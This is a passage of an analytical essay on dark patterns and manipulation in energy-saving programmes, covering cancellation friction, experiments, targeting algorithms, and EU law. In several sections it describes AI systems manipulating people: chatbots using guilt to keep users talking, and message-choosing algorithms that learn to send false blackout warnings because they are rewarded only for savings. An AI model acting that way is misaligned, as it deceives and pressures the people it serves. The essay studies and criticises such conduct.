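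The final cancellation screen can also mislead people who are trying to leave. *Staying at the Roach Motel* (2023), which compared how subscriptions are sold and cancelled in several countries, describes a *Financial Times* page that showed a reader trying to cancel a button labelled "Confirm change". Pressing it bought an annual offer. A utility could do the same with a button that appeared to end enrolment but only reduced the number of demand-response events.

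### Measuring the way out

A regulator who wants leaving to be as easy as joining has to measure both. Suppose joining a programme takes three screens, one prompt and one typed account number, and leaving takes six screens and three prompts but no typing. An auditor could give each item a weight and add them up:

cost = (weight × screens) + (weight × prompts) + (weight × typed entries)

If a screen counts as one point, a prompt as one and typing as four, joining scores 8 and leaving scores 9, which looks nearly fair. If every step counts as one point, joining scores only 5 and leaving still scores 9. A company could choose the weights that make its programme look fairer.

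*Redesigning Trust* (2026), a paper on financial interfaces, avoids this by comparing each quantity separately. Under its rule, leaving must not take more screens, prompts or typing than joining. If a company meets all three conditions, the weighted total of the three is also no higher for leaving than for joining, whatever non-negative weights are used. The company in the example fails on screens and prompts, and it cannot make up for this by asking for less typing.

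Counting the steps needed to leave a programme can understate how hard it is to leave. Southern California Edison's customers might have needed only one phone call, but they first had to find the relevant line in the terms. A fair test would therefore start from the home page or a search engine and include the time ordinary customers take to find out how to leave.

### How strongly these designs change choices

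The best-known experiment is in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz. They offered nearly 2,000 American adults a paid data protection plan of doubtful value. One group could simply accept or decline. A second saw mild dark patterns, such as a "recommended" label on the option to accept and a refusal option worded to make people uneasy. A third saw aggressive ones, which made people who tried to refuse sit through several more screens.

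| Design | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

Of 1,000 people who saw the mild version, about 258 would accept, and 113 of them would have accepted anyway. The design therefore accounts for more than half of the acceptances in the mild version and nearly three-quarters in the aggressive one. If a thermostat programme recruited this way, its enrolment figures would be a poor measure of how many households wanted to be in it.

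The aggressive version annoyed people, so a company that cares about its reputation has more reason to choose the mild one. The OECD's review of the evidence also suggests that milder patterns can be at least as effective. Preselecting an option or making it hard to decline may work as well as nagging or playing on emotions, and hiding information works much better than claiming scarcity. The effects also seem stronger when a company combines several patterns and on phones, where most customers receive event notices. The review also describes an American ticket reseller that tested hiding its compulsory fees until the end of the purchase. Customers spent over 20% more when the fees were hidden, and the company went back to hiding them.

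These rates would not carry over directly to electricity. Participants in the first experiment made a single choice in an online survey about a product they had never heard of, whereas a utility's customers already know the company. The size of an effect also does not show whether a design is a dark pattern. Sacramento's opt-out default moved more people than the aggressive patterns did, but the utility announced it by letter and let households leave with a text message.

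### Chatbots and devices in the home

Unlike a screen with a fixed set of buttons, a chatbot can respond when a user refuses. *Rules Of Engagement* (2022) urged designers of conversational systems to learn from the history of dark patterns before the same tactics spread to those systems, and by 2025 researchers were finding them there.

In *DarkBench*, published that year, Esben Kran and colleagues put 660 prompts to language models from five companies. They looked for six kinds of behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, trying to keep the user talking, and quietly changing the meaning of a text the model was asked to rephrase. On average they found such behaviour in 48% of the conversations. Other language models graded the responses, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the method is now more useful than the 48% figure. A utility could use the method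 to test whether its chatbot recommends the utility's own programme when a customer asks about a rival's.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, respond when users say goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, more than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the person from leaving, such as guilt or a hint of something interesting to come. When the researchers tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults, the most effective increased chatting after the goodbye up to fourteenfold. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

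Few customers are attached to their utility's chatbot, so the effect would probably be much smaller there, but the setting is otherwise similar. A customer who types "stop the event" might get the reply, "Sure! Before I do, would you like to see how much your street has saved?" Every extra exchange keeps the air conditioner off for another minute, and some people will put the phone down before the bot has done what they asked. A utility can prevent this by requiring the chatbot to carry out an override before it says anything else.

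Evidence on physical devices is thinner. Monica Kowalczyk and colleagues examined 57 popular smart home devices in 2023 and found that dark patterns were pervasive, most of all in speakers, doorbells and cameras. *Dark Haptics* (2025) extends the research to touch, such as vibrations that steer the user. A thermostat dial could turn smoothly towards the setting the utility prefers and buzz unpleasantly in the other direction, which an auditor working from screenshots would miss.

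### What the lists leave out

The taxonomies mostly describe what is on a screen at a given moment. Gray and colleagues recognise that some patterns, such as the roach motel, take effect over several interactions, and other researchers have begun to study whole sequences. *Deception by Design* (2026) audited a McDonald's self-ordering kiosk by having researchers act as a hurried customer and record patterns on each screen, between screens and in the service as a whole. Pressure and obstruction recurred throughout the twelve steps, so an audit of any single screen would have understated them.

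Unlike a kiosk order, which lasts a few minutes and shows every customer much the same screens, an energy programme can last for years and treat each household differently. Suppose that in May an app sends a woman a message about money, which she ignores, and then one about her neighbours, which she acts on. In June it sends the neighbours message before every event. In July she opens the page for leaving the programme but doesn't finish, and the app records that she hesitated. In August, when she returns to the page, it offers her a $10 bonus that it never offers to customers who leave without hesitating. A reviewer could approve each of these screens, but together they show that the company is learning what she finds hard to resist.

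The list by Gray and colleagues includes an entry called "personalization" but gives no concrete examples of it. That may be unavoidable, since a personalised pattern looks different for each person, so no single screenshot can represent it. The disparate treatment attribute comes closer to describing such patterns because it concerns differences between groups of users, but an auditor could detect it only by comparing what many customers received.

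In the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) make the same complaint about European law. They argue that current rules focus on whether a company impaired a particular decision, while the designs that worry them wear people down over time. In *Breaking the extractive digital business model*, written for a network of digital rights groups, Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2026) want regulators to count friction that builds up across several steps. Both are advocacy papers about online services in general, but their point is quite relevant to a programme that contacts the same household fifteen times a summer. The OECD notes that a dark pattern can appear without anyone having chosen it, when software tests versions of an interface by itself and keeps the best performer.

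### Whether a good purpose makes a pattern bright

Designers also use these techniques for ends they consider good, and the results are known as bright patterns. A cookie notice might make "Refuse tracking" a large coloured button and hide "Accept" behind a link. An energy app could similarly help the grid by showing a prominent button for staying in a demand-response event and a faint one for leaving it. Nearly all lists of dark patterns come from shopping, games and privacy, where the company gains and the user loses, so they offer little guidance when the user gives up some comfort to help prevent a blackout.

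Definitions of dark patterns differ on whether the design's purpose matters. Among those collected by the Dutch consumer authority ACM (2023), Gray and others (2018) describe user value giving way to "shareholder value", and Brignull (2013) describes designs that "do not have the user's interests in mind". Under Gray's definition, a non-profit utility that steers its customers to protect the grid is not using a dark pattern. Under Californian and European law, the test is whether the design impairs people's ability to choose, whatever its purpose.

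Supporters of bright patterns can point out that retailers already steer customers. The Australian government's behavioural economics unit, BETA, found that complicated plans, bundles and too many options kept households on expensive energy contracts. It improved the official comparison website by guiding people through the questions and drawing their attention to the main costs. If a public body had refused on principle to influence anyone, it would have left the retailers' influence in place. Supporters can also appeal to what Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer call collective welfare, since a few thousand people who let an event continue may spare a whole district a power cut.

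One objection to bright patterns is that they work on people in the same way as dark patterns, whoever benefits. *Hell is Paved with Good Intentions* (2024) reports that bright patterns for privacy altered users' choices much as dark ones do, and so restricted their ability to make informed decisions. A person who refuses tracking because the refusal button was bigger has learned nothing about tracking, and will probably accept it on the next site where the buttons are reversed. Bright patterns can also harm collective welfare. Mathur and her co-authors note that shoppers wary of false scarcity may miss genuine offers. Similarly, households that have received false alarms about the grid may ignore real ones.

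The autonomy objection can be too broad. Mathur and her co-authors concede that it condemns any interface that interferes with a decision, even one that leaves everybody better off. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) defines dark patterns as software that "covertly or overtly" makes people do what they otherwise would not. Taken literally, this definition includes an honest text message about a power shortage.

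BETA's website is easier to defend than the energy app because it helped people find the cheaper plan they had come for and still showed them the other plans. A bright cookie notice at least protects the person it steers. The energy app steers its users for other people's benefit, and often for the company's too, since an aggregator earns more when fewer customers override. That makes its claim to a public purpose harder to check. The technique is also less necessary in the app, because a plain alert about a real shortage can reduce overrides by itself, as Anderson and colleagues found in California.

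A company can also refuse both kinds of steering. Gray and colleagues mention a growing collection of "fair patterns" that counter particular dark patterns. In the energy app, a fair pattern would be two buttons of equal size below a sentence giving the reason for the event. A utility that believed a real shortage justified extra steps before an override could explain them on the first screen: "We have added two steps tonight because the grid is short of power." Many customers would accept that during a heatwave, but hardly any would on an ordinary day.

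## What a system learns when it is rewarded for load reduction

A company can mislead its customers without anyone deciding to, simply by letting software try several messages, measure how much electricity each one saves and keep the most effective. The software predicts how each household will respond to a message, report or offer, and uses the results to choose what to send next. Both steps are ordinary statistics, and whether they serve customers depends largely on the software's objective.

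### Predicting a household's response

A home with a large air conditioner will use a lot of electricity on a hot evening whether or not its owner gets a message. A utility that wants to know whom to write to therefore needs to predict the difference the message makes:

response(x) = average use without the message − average use with it, for households with characteristics x

The characteristics x are whatever the company knows about the household, such as past use, the size of the home or the age of the account holder. Nobody can observe the same household on the same evening both with and without the message, so the estimate has to come from a randomised trial. If, among similar homes, those that got the message averaged 4.6 kWh and those that did not averaged 5.0 kWh, the predicted response is 0.4 kWh.

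With a dozen characteristics, there are too many kinds of home to compare by hand. A causal forest is a machine-learning method that splits households into smaller and smaller groups, for example by past use and then by home value, choosing the splits where the effect of the message differs most between the two sides. It repeats this on thousands of random subsamples and averages the results, so a split produced by chance has little influence.

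Knittel and Stolper (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, applied a causal forest to the home energy reports of Eversource, the largest electric utility in New England. The company had sent them in randomised waves, fifteen of which covered 902,581 customers. The average household saved 9 kWh a month, or about 1%, but predicted savings ranged from about 1 to 33 kWh. To decide which households were worth writing to, the researchers calculated:

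yearly net benefit = monthly saving × 12 × $0.065 + willingness to pay − $7

The 6.5 cents is the cost to society of supplying a kilowatt-hour, including pollution, and the $7 is the cost of sending one household reports for a year. Willingness to pay is what the household would give to receive the reports, and it is negative if the household would pay to avoid them. The researchers estimated it from Allcott and Kessler's experiment. Without that term, a household that saves the average 9 kWh a month yields $7.02 a year, barely more than the $7 cost. One that saves 33 kWh a month yields $25.74, and one that saves 1 kWh yields 78 cents.

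Knittel and Stolper trained the forest on half of their sample and used it to choose 66,256 households in the other half. The actual programme had sent reports to 102,853 of those 123,698 households. The yearly net benefit rose from $0.58 to $2.79 per household in the sample. When they trained the forest on the 2014 waves and applied it to later waves, whose customers were rather different, the benefit was still about three times that of the actual programme.

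A much simpler model that used only past electricity consumption did almost as well. The forest beat it by about 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. A utility could therefore get most of the gain without collecting anyone's age, income or education.

### Relevance and susceptibility

The households that responded most differed from those that responded least in several ways.

| Average | Strongest fifth of responders | Weakest fifth |
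|---|---|---|
| Electricity use before the reports | 1,261 kWh a month | 783 kWh a month |
| Home value | $355,759 | $460,184 |
| Age | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| Education, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.22 | 3.35 |

The strong responders used 61% more electricity, which suggests that the reports were relevant to them, because a household that uses more has more to save and better reason to read advice about it. They were also slightly older and less educated. Such people might respond more because an official-looking letter worries them more, but they might just as easily have older appliances. The gaps in age and education are small compared with the gap in electricity use, so relevance probably explains most of the result.

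The forest predicts how many kilowatt-hours a household will save, but not why. Suppose it predicts a saving of 20 kWh a month for each of two homes. In one, a family will read the report and unplug an old refrigerator in the garage. In the other, a 78-year-old widow will sit in the dark because the report frightened her. The forest gives both homes the same score, even though choosing the family is targeting on relevance and choosing the widow because she frightens easily is targeting on susceptibility.

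Knittel and Stolper's formula is better than one that counts only electricity because it includes willingness to pay. If the widow would pay $10 a year to avoid the reports, her net benefit is $15.60 − $10 − $7, or −$1.40, so she gets no reports. A system rewarded for savings alone would put her near the top of its list. But the safeguard is rough because the researchers predicted willingness to pay from traits such as income, retirement and marriage. The prediction reflects what people like her tend to feel, so it would miss a widow who is frightened by her reports if similar people enjoy theirs.

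### Letting some households choose

A company can also learn which households would benefit by asking them. *Choosing Who Chooses* (Ida, Ishihara and colleagues, 2022) combined asking with prediction in a rebate trial in Japan. For one week in August 2020, participants earned 100 yen, about a dollar, for each kilowatt-hour they cut from their baseline use between 1 and 5 p.m. The researchers randomly assigned 1,486 households to the rebate, 1,577 to no rebate and 807 to choose for themselves. Only 37% of those with a choice joined, although the rebate could not cost them anything.

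Each participant cost the programme about 291 yen to serve, so it lost money on people who saved very little. For each kind of household, the researchers estimated the net benefit to society of leaving it out, enrolling it or letting it choose, and picked the option with the highest. Choice is best where the people who would join save enough to cover their cost and the people who would decline would not save enough if enrolled. The resulting rule leaves out 24% of households, enrols 31% and lets 45% choose. According to Ida and colleagues, its gain is more than double that of the best rule that gives nobody a choice.

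For nearly half of the households, then, their own decision revealed something useful that the company's data did not contain. That holds only if they made a real choice and were not signed up through a dark pattern. The rule is also uncomfortable because it enrols some people without asking and denies others an offer they might have liked. It is judged by the total benefit to society, and the households in the trial had all volunteered for the experiment.

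### An algorithm that learns which message to send

These studies estimated the responses and then chose the households, whereas a bandit algorithm does both at once. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide his coins between trying them all and playing the one that has paid best so far.

A simple version for energy messages keeps an average saving, Q, for each message. Before an event it sends a random 10% of households a message picked at random, and sends everyone else the message with the highest Q. Afterwards it updates the average for each message it sent:

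new Q = old Q + (measured saving − old Q) ÷ n

n is the number of times the algorithm has sent that message. If a message has saved an average of 0.30 kWh across 99 households and the hundredth household saves 1.30 kWh, Q rises to 0.31. A contextual bandit, the personalised version, keeps a separate estimate for each kind of household, so different homes get different messages.

The Californian baseline that Gillan and colleagues tested had errors of about 0.5 kWh in a one-hour event. With errors that large, an algorithm would need roughly 560 readings of each message to detect a difference of 0.06 kWh with reasonable confidence. A utility with hundreds of thousands of customers collects that many in one evening, but a single household with fifteen events a summer would never supply them. The software therefore has to learn which messages work on types of people, and a customer may receive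 a guilt-inducing message because it worked on similar customers.

Suppose a utility gives the algorithm three messages for an ordinary evening. The figures are invented.

| Message | Saving per household | Readers left with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| A: an honest estimate of what the household could save | 0.30 kWh | 5% |
| B: a warning of a blackout that nobody expects | 0.42 kWh | 50% |
| C: a reproach for leaving the work to others | 0.36 kWh | 25% |

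If the algorithm is rewarded only for the kilowatt-hours it saves, it settles on B. In a programme with 10,000 households, it then sends B to 9,000 as the current best and one of the three at random to the other 1,000. This saves about 4,140 kWh and leaves about 4,770 people with a false belief. Sending everyone A would save 3,000 kWh and mislead 500. By using the algorithm instead, the utility saves 1,140 kWh more and misleads almost four more people for each extra kWh. Its staff might never notice the false beliefs, because meters record only electricity use.

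### A price on deception

The utility could survey a random sample of readers after each event and subtract a penalty for the share who were misled:

score = saving − w × share misled

The weight w is the number of kilowatt-hours the utility would give up to avoid misleading one person.

| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.420 | 0.360 | B |
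| 0.20 | 0.290 | 0.320 | 0.310 | B |
| 0.27 | 0.287 | 0.285 | 0.293 | C |
| 0.40 | 0.280 | 0.220 | 0.260 | A |

The false alarm (B) saves 0.06 kWh more than the reproach (C) and misleads another 25% of readers, so the two tie when 0.25w = 0.06, at w = 0.24. The reproach saves 0.06 kWh more than the honest estimate (A) and misleads another 20%, so those two tie at w = 0.30. The algorithm therefore sends the false alarm below 0.24, the reproach between 0.24 and 0.30, and the honest estimate above 0.30. A manager who raised the weight from 0.20 to 0.27 might be pleased that the false alarms had stopped, although the software had only switched to reproaches, which mislead fewer readers but are still manipulative.

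Even with a penalty on deception, the system will send a deceptive message whenever the savings are large enough to outweigh the penalty. Suppose the utility chooses w = 0.35, which selects A on an ordinary evening. On a hotter evening, when the grid still has power to spare, every message saves twice as much. The scores become 0.58 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.63 for C, so the system sends the false alarm, B, again. The penalty would fail in the same way if someone added a message that was more misleading but also much more effective.

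Under a hard rule, the utility instead tells the algorithm to save as much as it can using only messages that mislead no more than 10% of readers. Only message A qualifies, on hot evenings as well as ordinary ones, however much the others would save. The limit cannot be zero, because some people misread even a careful message.

A hard limit on the share of readers misled has weaknesses too. A message that misleads 9% of readers can pass just like one that misleads 1%, so it makes sense to keep a penalty for misleading readers when the system chooses among permitted messages. An average can also hide harm to a vulnerable group. If 15% of readers are over 75 and a message misleads 40% of them but only 3.5% of everyone else, it misleads about 9% overall and passes. The limit has to apply to each group separately, because a contextual bandit could learn to send that message mainly to people over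 75.

A more serious problem is that influence can be wrong without creating false beliefs. If a copywriter corrected every misleading phrase in C but kept the reproach, the message would mislead nobody, pass the limit, incur no penalty and beat A by 0.06 kWh. A survey of beliefs would not detect such messages, so a utility that objects to guilt has to keep them out of the set the algorithm can choose from.

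### When influence changes what people want

The simple bandit treats each evening as unaffected by earlier ones, but utilities contact the same households every summer. Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of repeated rebates in *Dynamic Targeting*. In another Japanese rebate trial, with 2,400 households according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, they randomly assigned households to be offered the rebate in both of two periods, only the first, only the second, or neither.

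This design separates three effects. Households may learn how to respond to the rebate, in which case those rewarded in both periods save more in the second than those rewarded only in the second. They may also form a habit, in which case those rewarded only in the first period still use less in the second than those never rewarded. The planner can also use households' first response to decide whom to reward next, which the researchers call screening. A rule that used all three effects produced nearly twice the gain of targeting on initial data alone and, by Ida and colleagues' estimate, more than five times the gain of treating everyone alike.

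Habits are often welcome. Someone who now runs the dishwasher at ten out of habit saves money with no further effort. But a system that can change habits can also gain by changing what people worry about. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that software optimising over a long period has more opportunity to manipulate, because it can shift a person through many small actions.

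Suppose an honest message saves 0.30 kWh on each of ten evenings, for a total of 3.0 kWh. An alarming message saves only 0.20 kWh on each of the first three evenings, because people find it odd. By the fourth evening it has made them anxious about the grid, and it saves 0.50 kWh on each of the remaining seven, for a total of 4.1 kWh. An algorithm that counts only tonight's saving would start with the honest message, but one that counts all ten evenings would choose the alarming one. Counting later savings also captures the value of habit formation in the Japanese trial, so a utility that ignored them would lose that benefit.

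At the end of such a season, customers might say in a survey that they were glad to get the messages, since they now think running an air conditioner at six is irresponsible. Their approval is weak evidence, because the messages helped create the standard the customers judge them by. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a system persuades its users that covert influence is legitimate persuasion. Designers should not rewrite their theory of manipulation to match what those users then say.

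School also changes what people value, and we don't dismiss a graduate's gratitude for that reason. Approval after influence can count for something if it survives a disclosure test. A utility can measure the change itself by randomly withholding the messages from some customers, as Opower's programmes do. It could ask both groups each year how much they worry about blackouts and how guilty they feel about using power in the evening. Carroll and colleagues prefer this kind of comparison to comparing people with their original views, since people also change for good reasons of their own. A gap between the groups would show that the messages had changed how people felt, but someone would still have to judge whether the grid's condition justified the change.

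Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries about the cumulative effect of such changes. He argues that if software frames one choice after another, people's priorities become less and less their own, and they stop learning by trial and error. He also notes that researchers have struggled to find framing effects that reliably matter, which suggests that most attempts at steering will fail. This offers limited reassurance about a bandit algorithm, which can easily try hundreds of wordings and keep the few that work.

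### Manipulation without an intention

An algorithm that selects the false alarm has no view about what readers should believe, and the utility's staff may never have meant to deceive anyone. Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation depends on what the influencer is trying to do, so it is hard to identify a manipulator here on that account. Yet half of the readers wrongly believe a blackout is coming, and that false belief is why the message saves more electricity than the honest one.

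Carroll and colleagues describe four features of AI manipulation that researchers can examine separately. The last column shows how they apply to the algorithm that picks B.

| Feature | What it means | The algorithm that picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Changing people raises the system's reward | Present, since alarmed readers use less |
| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how its behaviour affects its objective | Partly present, since it compares expected savings but has no data on beliefs |
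| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | High, since readers see one message and not how the software chose it |
| Harm | People would have been better off without the influence | Mixed: a slightly lower bill, against lost comfort and needless worry |

An incentive to mislead people proves little by itself, since a poorly trained system may never act on it and a system that behaves at random could mislead people without one. The researchers use intent, in a limited sense, to separate accidents from a systematic pattern. They cite a definition by Henry Ashton under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result and benefits from it. By this definition, the bandit intends the electricity saving but not the false belief, which it neither observes nor predicts. A language model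 that planned its messages and wrote in its notes that the customer would believe there was an emergency would meet much more of the definition. Carroll and colleagues insist that describing a system's intent in this way does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) distinguishes covertness about an intent from covertness about the means. Electricity customers mostly know that the utility wants them to use less, so the covertness here is about the means.

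*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing an intention to a system from its designers, its users or the product's purpose, or replacing intention with foreseeable harm, as in negligence. This approach fits the example well because someone at the utility put a false blackout warning among the options and rewarded the algorithm for savings alone, and anyone could have foreseen the result. It fits less well when a language model writes new messages every evening, since nobody chose the wording in advance. The company could still foresee that rewarding savings alone would favour misleading messages if the model produced them.

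Klenk's carelessness account, which he now calls the indifference view, does not require intention. Whether a message is manipulative can depend on its function instead, so message B is manipulative if the software selected it only because it saves electricity.

Klenk suggests checking for indifference by comparing what the system sent with what it would have sent if its aim had been to reveal reasons. In the example that would be A, so sending B is a sign of indifference. The comparison misses an equally indifferent system that sends A only because A saved the most that month. That system will switch as soon as something else works better, so an auditor would also have to look at the reward. Klenk admits that on his view generative AI might be manipulative by nature, in which case the term couldn't separate good systems from bad ones. The risk is smaller for a utility's software, because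 its reward and limits are written down and can differ between systems. An algorithm allowed to send only accurate messages is at least partly sensitive to whether people get good reasons.

Which account is right makes little difference to the customer who sat through a hot evening because of B. It matters more for deciding whom to hold responsible. On every account except Noggle's, the people who set the reward are the obvious candidates.

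### A dashboard that reads its users

Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning*, designed a system that adapts to the individual far more closely than a bandit with three messages. They built a household energy prototype at the University of Southern Denmark. A user lists her appliances on a web dashboard and changes their settings or hours of use. Meanwhile, the software records her clicks and how long she hesitates, and a program reads her facial expression.

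Language models then classify whether she is thinking intuitively or analytically, how ready she is to change her habits, and how much attention she has to spare. Another model call picks one of 23 nudging strategies to suit that profile. Further calls write the message, explain why she is seeing it, and adjust the font size, colours and type of chart.

A user may hesitate because she is confused and would like a simpler page, or because she is about to refuse, in which case a well-timed prompt could stop her. The design allows the system either to simplify the page or to send the prompt. Larger type is considerate to people with little attention to spare, but the paper also describes nudges that draw on automatic thinking, and the system classified 11 of its 15 test users as intuitive. Choosing a technique because a person is not deliberating comes close to what the first accounts of manipulation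 condemn.

In the researchers' design, one component concentrates on generating effective nudges, and a separate ethics module intercepts every message before it reaches the user. This separation lets developers test and improve the ethics module without changing the rest of the system. In the prototype, however, the ethics module only adds mandatory instructions to the language models' prompts, telling them to respect European law and avoid manipulative strategies. These instructions make a manipulative message less likely, but the prototype doesn't check finished messages and block the bad ones.

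Thirteen software architects evaluated the design from a diagram, a table of requirements and a document explaining the main decisions. They gave it an average of 4.62 out of 5 for meeting its requirements. Two of the five who agreed to a follow-up discussion praised the separate ethics module, one of them calling it "testable and auditable". Three raised concerns, including how to test a language model's classification of users when an update might change it. The ratings show that experienced engineers found the plan sensible, but they are not evidence that the module catches manipulative messages, because the architects judged documents and did not see it handle any messages.

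Fifteen users then tried the prototype for 20 to 30 minutes each, with no control group. They rated the nudges 4.73 out of 5 for being helpful and appropriate, and the explanations 4.27. Facial-analysis software estimated the probability that they looked happy at 0.00017 before a nudge and 0.0005 afterwards. The probability rose for every user, but practically all users looked neutral throughout. Santilli and colleagues conclude that people received the nudges well and did not perceive them as manipulative, though neither rating asked about manipulation. People are also poor judges of what has influenced them, as the doorhanger study in California found.

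The trial showed that the system runs from start to finish without failing. It did not measure anyone's electricity use or beliefs, so it cannot show that the nudges save energy or leave people better informed. The researchers acknowledge that the results may reflect novelty, and that facial expressions may not capture the feelings that sustain a change in behaviour. Their feasibility test required that the ethics module not block acceptable nudges, so a module that blocked nothing would have passed.

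Even a module that did inspect every message would not reliably stop a system rewarded for savings from misleading people. Suppose the module stops 95% of misleading messages, and the language model writes twenty of them over a summer. If each has the same independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is about 64%. A learning algorithm would then send that message to everybody because it saves more electricity than the honest ones.

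The prototype's records would help to catch this. They cover every step of each session, from the raw signals through the classification and the chosen strategy to the final message. An outsider could check them to see whether the system used certain strategies mainly on people it had classified as inattentive. Santilli and colleagues could also feed the module a few hundred messages like B and C and count how many it stops.

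## Where the law draws the line

The Danish prototype's developers told its language models to respect European law and avoid manipulative strategies. A system could obey the law and still manipulate households, because no single law covers all the ways an energy programme can influence them. Depending on the law, a regulator may have to show that someone is likely to suffer serious harm, that a company distorted a customer's decision, or only that the customer never agreed.

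Three invented cases help to compare the laws:

- **The prompt.** Software sends each customer whichever text saves the most electricity. Some get a false blackout warning. One conscientious woman gets a true message about how little she has saved compared with her neighbours.
- **The enrolment.** A utility moves customers to a critical-peak tariff, or into a thermostat programme, unless they object.
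- **The override.** The button that ends an event is three screens down.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and those that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply to the company that supplies the system and the company that uses it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

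Under the first ban, a regulator has to show four things:

1. The system uses a technique of this kind.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The false blackout warning probably meets the first three conditions. It deceives people into turning off the air conditioning. Lack of intent to deceive would not excuse the utility, since the effect is enough. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans also discuss systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

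Most energy prompts do not meet the fourth condition. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how vulnerable the people affected are, and whether small harms accumulate. A customer who turns off her air conditioning for three hours loses some comfort and is cool again by bedtime. If she would have paid a dollar to avoid each of fifteen such evenings, her loss over the summer is $15.

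Extreme heat could change the result because the guidelines count physical and psychological harm as well as financial loss, and saving energy in a heatwave can endanger people's health. An energy company is therefore most likely to break this ban by sending frightening messages on dangerously hot days, particularly to people it has on record as old or ill.

It is hard to see a warm evening as significant harm merely because many people had one. Still, small losses add up across households, and a dollar each from 450,000 households is $450,000. There is some support for counting harm this way, since the ban mentions harm to groups as well as to individuals and the guidelines treat scale as relevant.

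The true message to the conscientious woman is even further from the threshold. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws. The law firm Goodwin (2025) concludes that chatbots and customer service assistants have minimal obligations under the Act unless they are explicitly manipulative.

The Act hardly applies to the other two cases. A letter announcing an opt-out tariff and a badly placed button are not AI systems. Software that moved only inattentive customers to a worse tariff would be one, but inattention is not a listed vulnerability and a $40 loss is probably not significant harm. Being behind on bills is closer to the list, since one of the guidelines' examples is an algorithm that aims predatory financial products at people in dire financial circumstances. A utility that offers $5 for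 a hot night only to families in arrears selects people in the same way, though the harm is usually much smaller.

### The consumer law already in force

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a lower threshold. A regulator does not have to show harm, only that a practice is misleading, aggressive or careless of professional standards, and is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The directive binds any trader dealing with consumers, whether or not the trader uses AI. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), calls it a safety net that sets minimum requirements in every sector.

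The directive defines such decisions broadly. They include how to buy a product and whether to exercise a contractual right, and not acting also counts. Someone who leaves an event running because she cannot find the button has therefore made a decision that the directive covers. When authorities judge whether a practice is aggressive, they must also consider any onerous or disproportionate barrier that a trader puts in the way of contractual rights. If the contract lets her override the event, a button three screens down could well be such a barrier. If the contract removes the override on certain days, as a lockout does, she has no right for the company to obstruct, and the case depends on whether the company told her clearly before she joined.

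The false blackout warning looks like an ordinary misleading action, but it fits badly into the directive's list of practices that are always banned. The list includes exaggerating a risk to a family's security to make the family buy something, but the blackout warning asks the family to buy less. A regulator would have to rely on the general rules and show that the warning was likely to change people's decisions. The results of the utility's own tests to find the most effective text would be good evidence.

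The true message is hard to challenge under these rules. It misleads nobody, so to break them it would have to be aggressive, which here means that the utility exploited a position of power and significantly limited the woman's ability to make an informed decision. A weekly comparison hardly does that. In the 2024 *Compass Banca* case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions, but it did not treat framing as unfair in itself.

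The main protection against defaults concerns money. The Consumer Rights Directive requires express consent to any payment on top of the main price and lets customers reclaim payments for extras that the trader pre-selected. A pre-selected green option like the one in the German trial might break this rule, though a supplier could argue that green electricity is the main product, not an extra. Thermostat control costs the customer no money, so the rule does not apply to it.

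### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2005 directive. Under the *Proposal for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would keep the directive's general rules and its list of banned practices, add rules for digital markets, and apply directly instead of through 27 national laws. It would bind any trader that targets consumers in the EU, including those based elsewhere.

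The Digital Fairness Act is only a proposal, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, has taken a position on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The rules would apply twelve months after the regulation enters into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements that are widespread across the EU.

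**Interfaces.** Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, where it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive covers. Article 10 would cover every trader's online interface, including a utility's app or an aggregator's website.

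Harm is again not part of the test, and the false warning would fail if the company showed it in an app. The true message is a closer call because the law uses the word "manipulate", and philosophers disagree about what that means. The message passes if manipulation requires a false belief, but it fails if manipulation includes pressure chosen because a person is vulnerable to it, provided the regulator can find out how the software chose the message. Text messages and printed home energy reports may not count as online interfaces, in which case the general rules carried over from the directive would apply to them.

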